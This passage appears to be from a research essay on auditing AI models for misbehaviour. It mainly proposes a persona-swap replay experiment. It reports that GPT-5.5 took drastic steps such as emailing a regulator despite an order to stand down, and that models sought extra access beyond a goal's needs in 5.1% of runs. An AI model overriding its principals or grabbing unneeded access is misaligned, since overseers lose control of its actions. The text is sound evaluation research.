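The score fell for GPT-5.5 because making the audits more realistic removed the pressure that had prompted it to act drastically. In the original audits, it often took steps such as emailing a regulator after it found evidence of wrongdoing, received a blunt order to stand down and had nobody to turn to. The realistic audits never put it in that position, because so much pressure at once is unrealistic.

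Souly and colleagues kept the simulated environment but changed the nudges, deleting the auditor's instruction to find misalignment and the descriptions of what misaligned behaviour would look like. Refusals rose slightly in the Opus 4.5 preview and fell in Sonnet 4.5. There was no sabotage before the change, so the change couldn't reduce it.

*Instrumental Choices* (2026) measured instrumental behaviour, such as gaining extra access because it would help with a goal, in realistic environments with few nudges. The behaviour still appeared in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those. When it was permitted, it was 7.6 percentage points less common if it was no longer useful. A scenario can therefore contain an incentive even without an explicit nudge, and experimenters need to keep that incentive constant as well.

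The missing nudges probably explain a good part of the Gram result, since nudges are meant to produce the behaviour being counted, but the size of that part is unknown. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) uses a design that could help estimate it. The auditor gets the same written instructions in every condition, and only the supporting material changes, for example by adding a real codebase.

The same confusion arises in persona experiments. A researcher who makes the prompt for a ruthless trader persona more realistic may delete "make money at any cost", and so remove an instruction along with the artificial setting.

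### Swapping the persona

None of these studies isolates the effect of a persona, because Williams and colleagues changed the model and the others changed the task, the auditor's behaviour or the environment. No published study appears to have replaced one assigned persona with another in replayed user conversations and measured what the model did next.

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) shows why such a study would be useful. It analysed two studies in which the same model led people through the same reflection exercises. The system prompt called the model a "career reflection facilitator" in one and a "conversation partner" in the other. The participants also differed, which could have caused the change in the model's behaviour. Replaying the same participants' messages under both prompts would rule out that explanation. The prompts also differed in their rules, such as whether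 to ask one question at a time, so the researchers would have to hold those constant to isolate the effect of the role.

The closest existing experiment is Fraile Navarro's reconstruction of the faulty agent Paul. He replayed the recovered conversation word for word with the persona in every system prompt, and the agent never lost its identity. But the block deleted by the software fault had contained instructions for the automated checks and information about the chat channel as well as the persona. The agent recovered even when he restored the block without an explicit note naming the channel. The study measured only the agent's identity, not its decisions.

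A cleaner experiment is possible with existing methods. For the cautious engineer, it could work like this:

1. Sample user messages at random from a product that already uses an engineer persona, and cut each conversation after the sampled message.
2. Make copies that differ only in the persona sentence. One keeps the original, one says "You are a cautious engineer", one has no persona and one has an irrelevant sentence of the same length. The other instructions, the history, the tools and the files stay the same.
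3. Have the same model version answer each copy several times, in separate sessions and with the same tool simulator.
4. Score the replies by a rule fixed in advance, with a grader that can't see the system prompt.
5. Measure evaluation awareness separately for each persona.

The persona effect is the average difference in score between the new persona and the original. Suppose the new persona's effect on refusals varies between conversations with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and refusal rates are near one half. A thousand conversations with two runs per persona then give a 95% margin of error of about 3 points. Two thousand conversations with one run per persona would be about as precise, but only repeated runs show how often the reply changes by chance.

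### Limits of the swap

The main weakness is that the original persona helped to write the history, so the swap, like persona removal, measures only the direct effect on the next reply. The old replies may also make the new persona respond more like the original. *CAPE* (2025) demonstrated this kind of influence by inserting false answers into the history of a personality test, so that the model seemed to have chosen option (c) every time. All the models then chose (c) more often, and two older ones, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, switched to it completely.

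Replaying only opening messages avoids the problem, because the old persona hasn't replied yet, but it gives up the long histories that make replay attractive. A developer who has tried the new persona on a small share of users can use those conversations as histories too. Comparing the model's replies across the two kinds of history shows how much it matters which persona wrote the earlier turns, just as OpenAI compared GPT-5.4's replies to two sets of conversations.

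A mismatched history can also make the context look strange to the model, for example when the prompt calls it cautious but the history shows it cheerfully installing five untested updates.

Users also can't react to the new replies. A simulated user can respond instead, as in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), which rewrote one message in a simulated mental-health conversation, kept everything before it fixed and generated what followed. But *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that fully simulated participants had conversations unlike those of real people, so it replayed single messages instead. In preliminary tests, Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns. Fewer turns may therefore be enough to predict misbehaviour rates, but a persona's effect may build up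 over several turns.

Detecting changes in rare behaviour requires very large samples. If a new persona doubles a type of misbehaviour from 10 to 20 cases per 100,000 replies, a study needs roughly 235,000 replies per persona for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this in the analysis would reduce that number, provided the researchers know in advance which conversations are risky.

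The best data are private, but outside researchers can use WildChat, a public set of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models, their predictions of misbehaviour rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. They tested only chat, so this result gives little support for using old public conversations to predict how an agent behaves. Testing a developer's persona properly would require the developer's own logs, with the users' permission.
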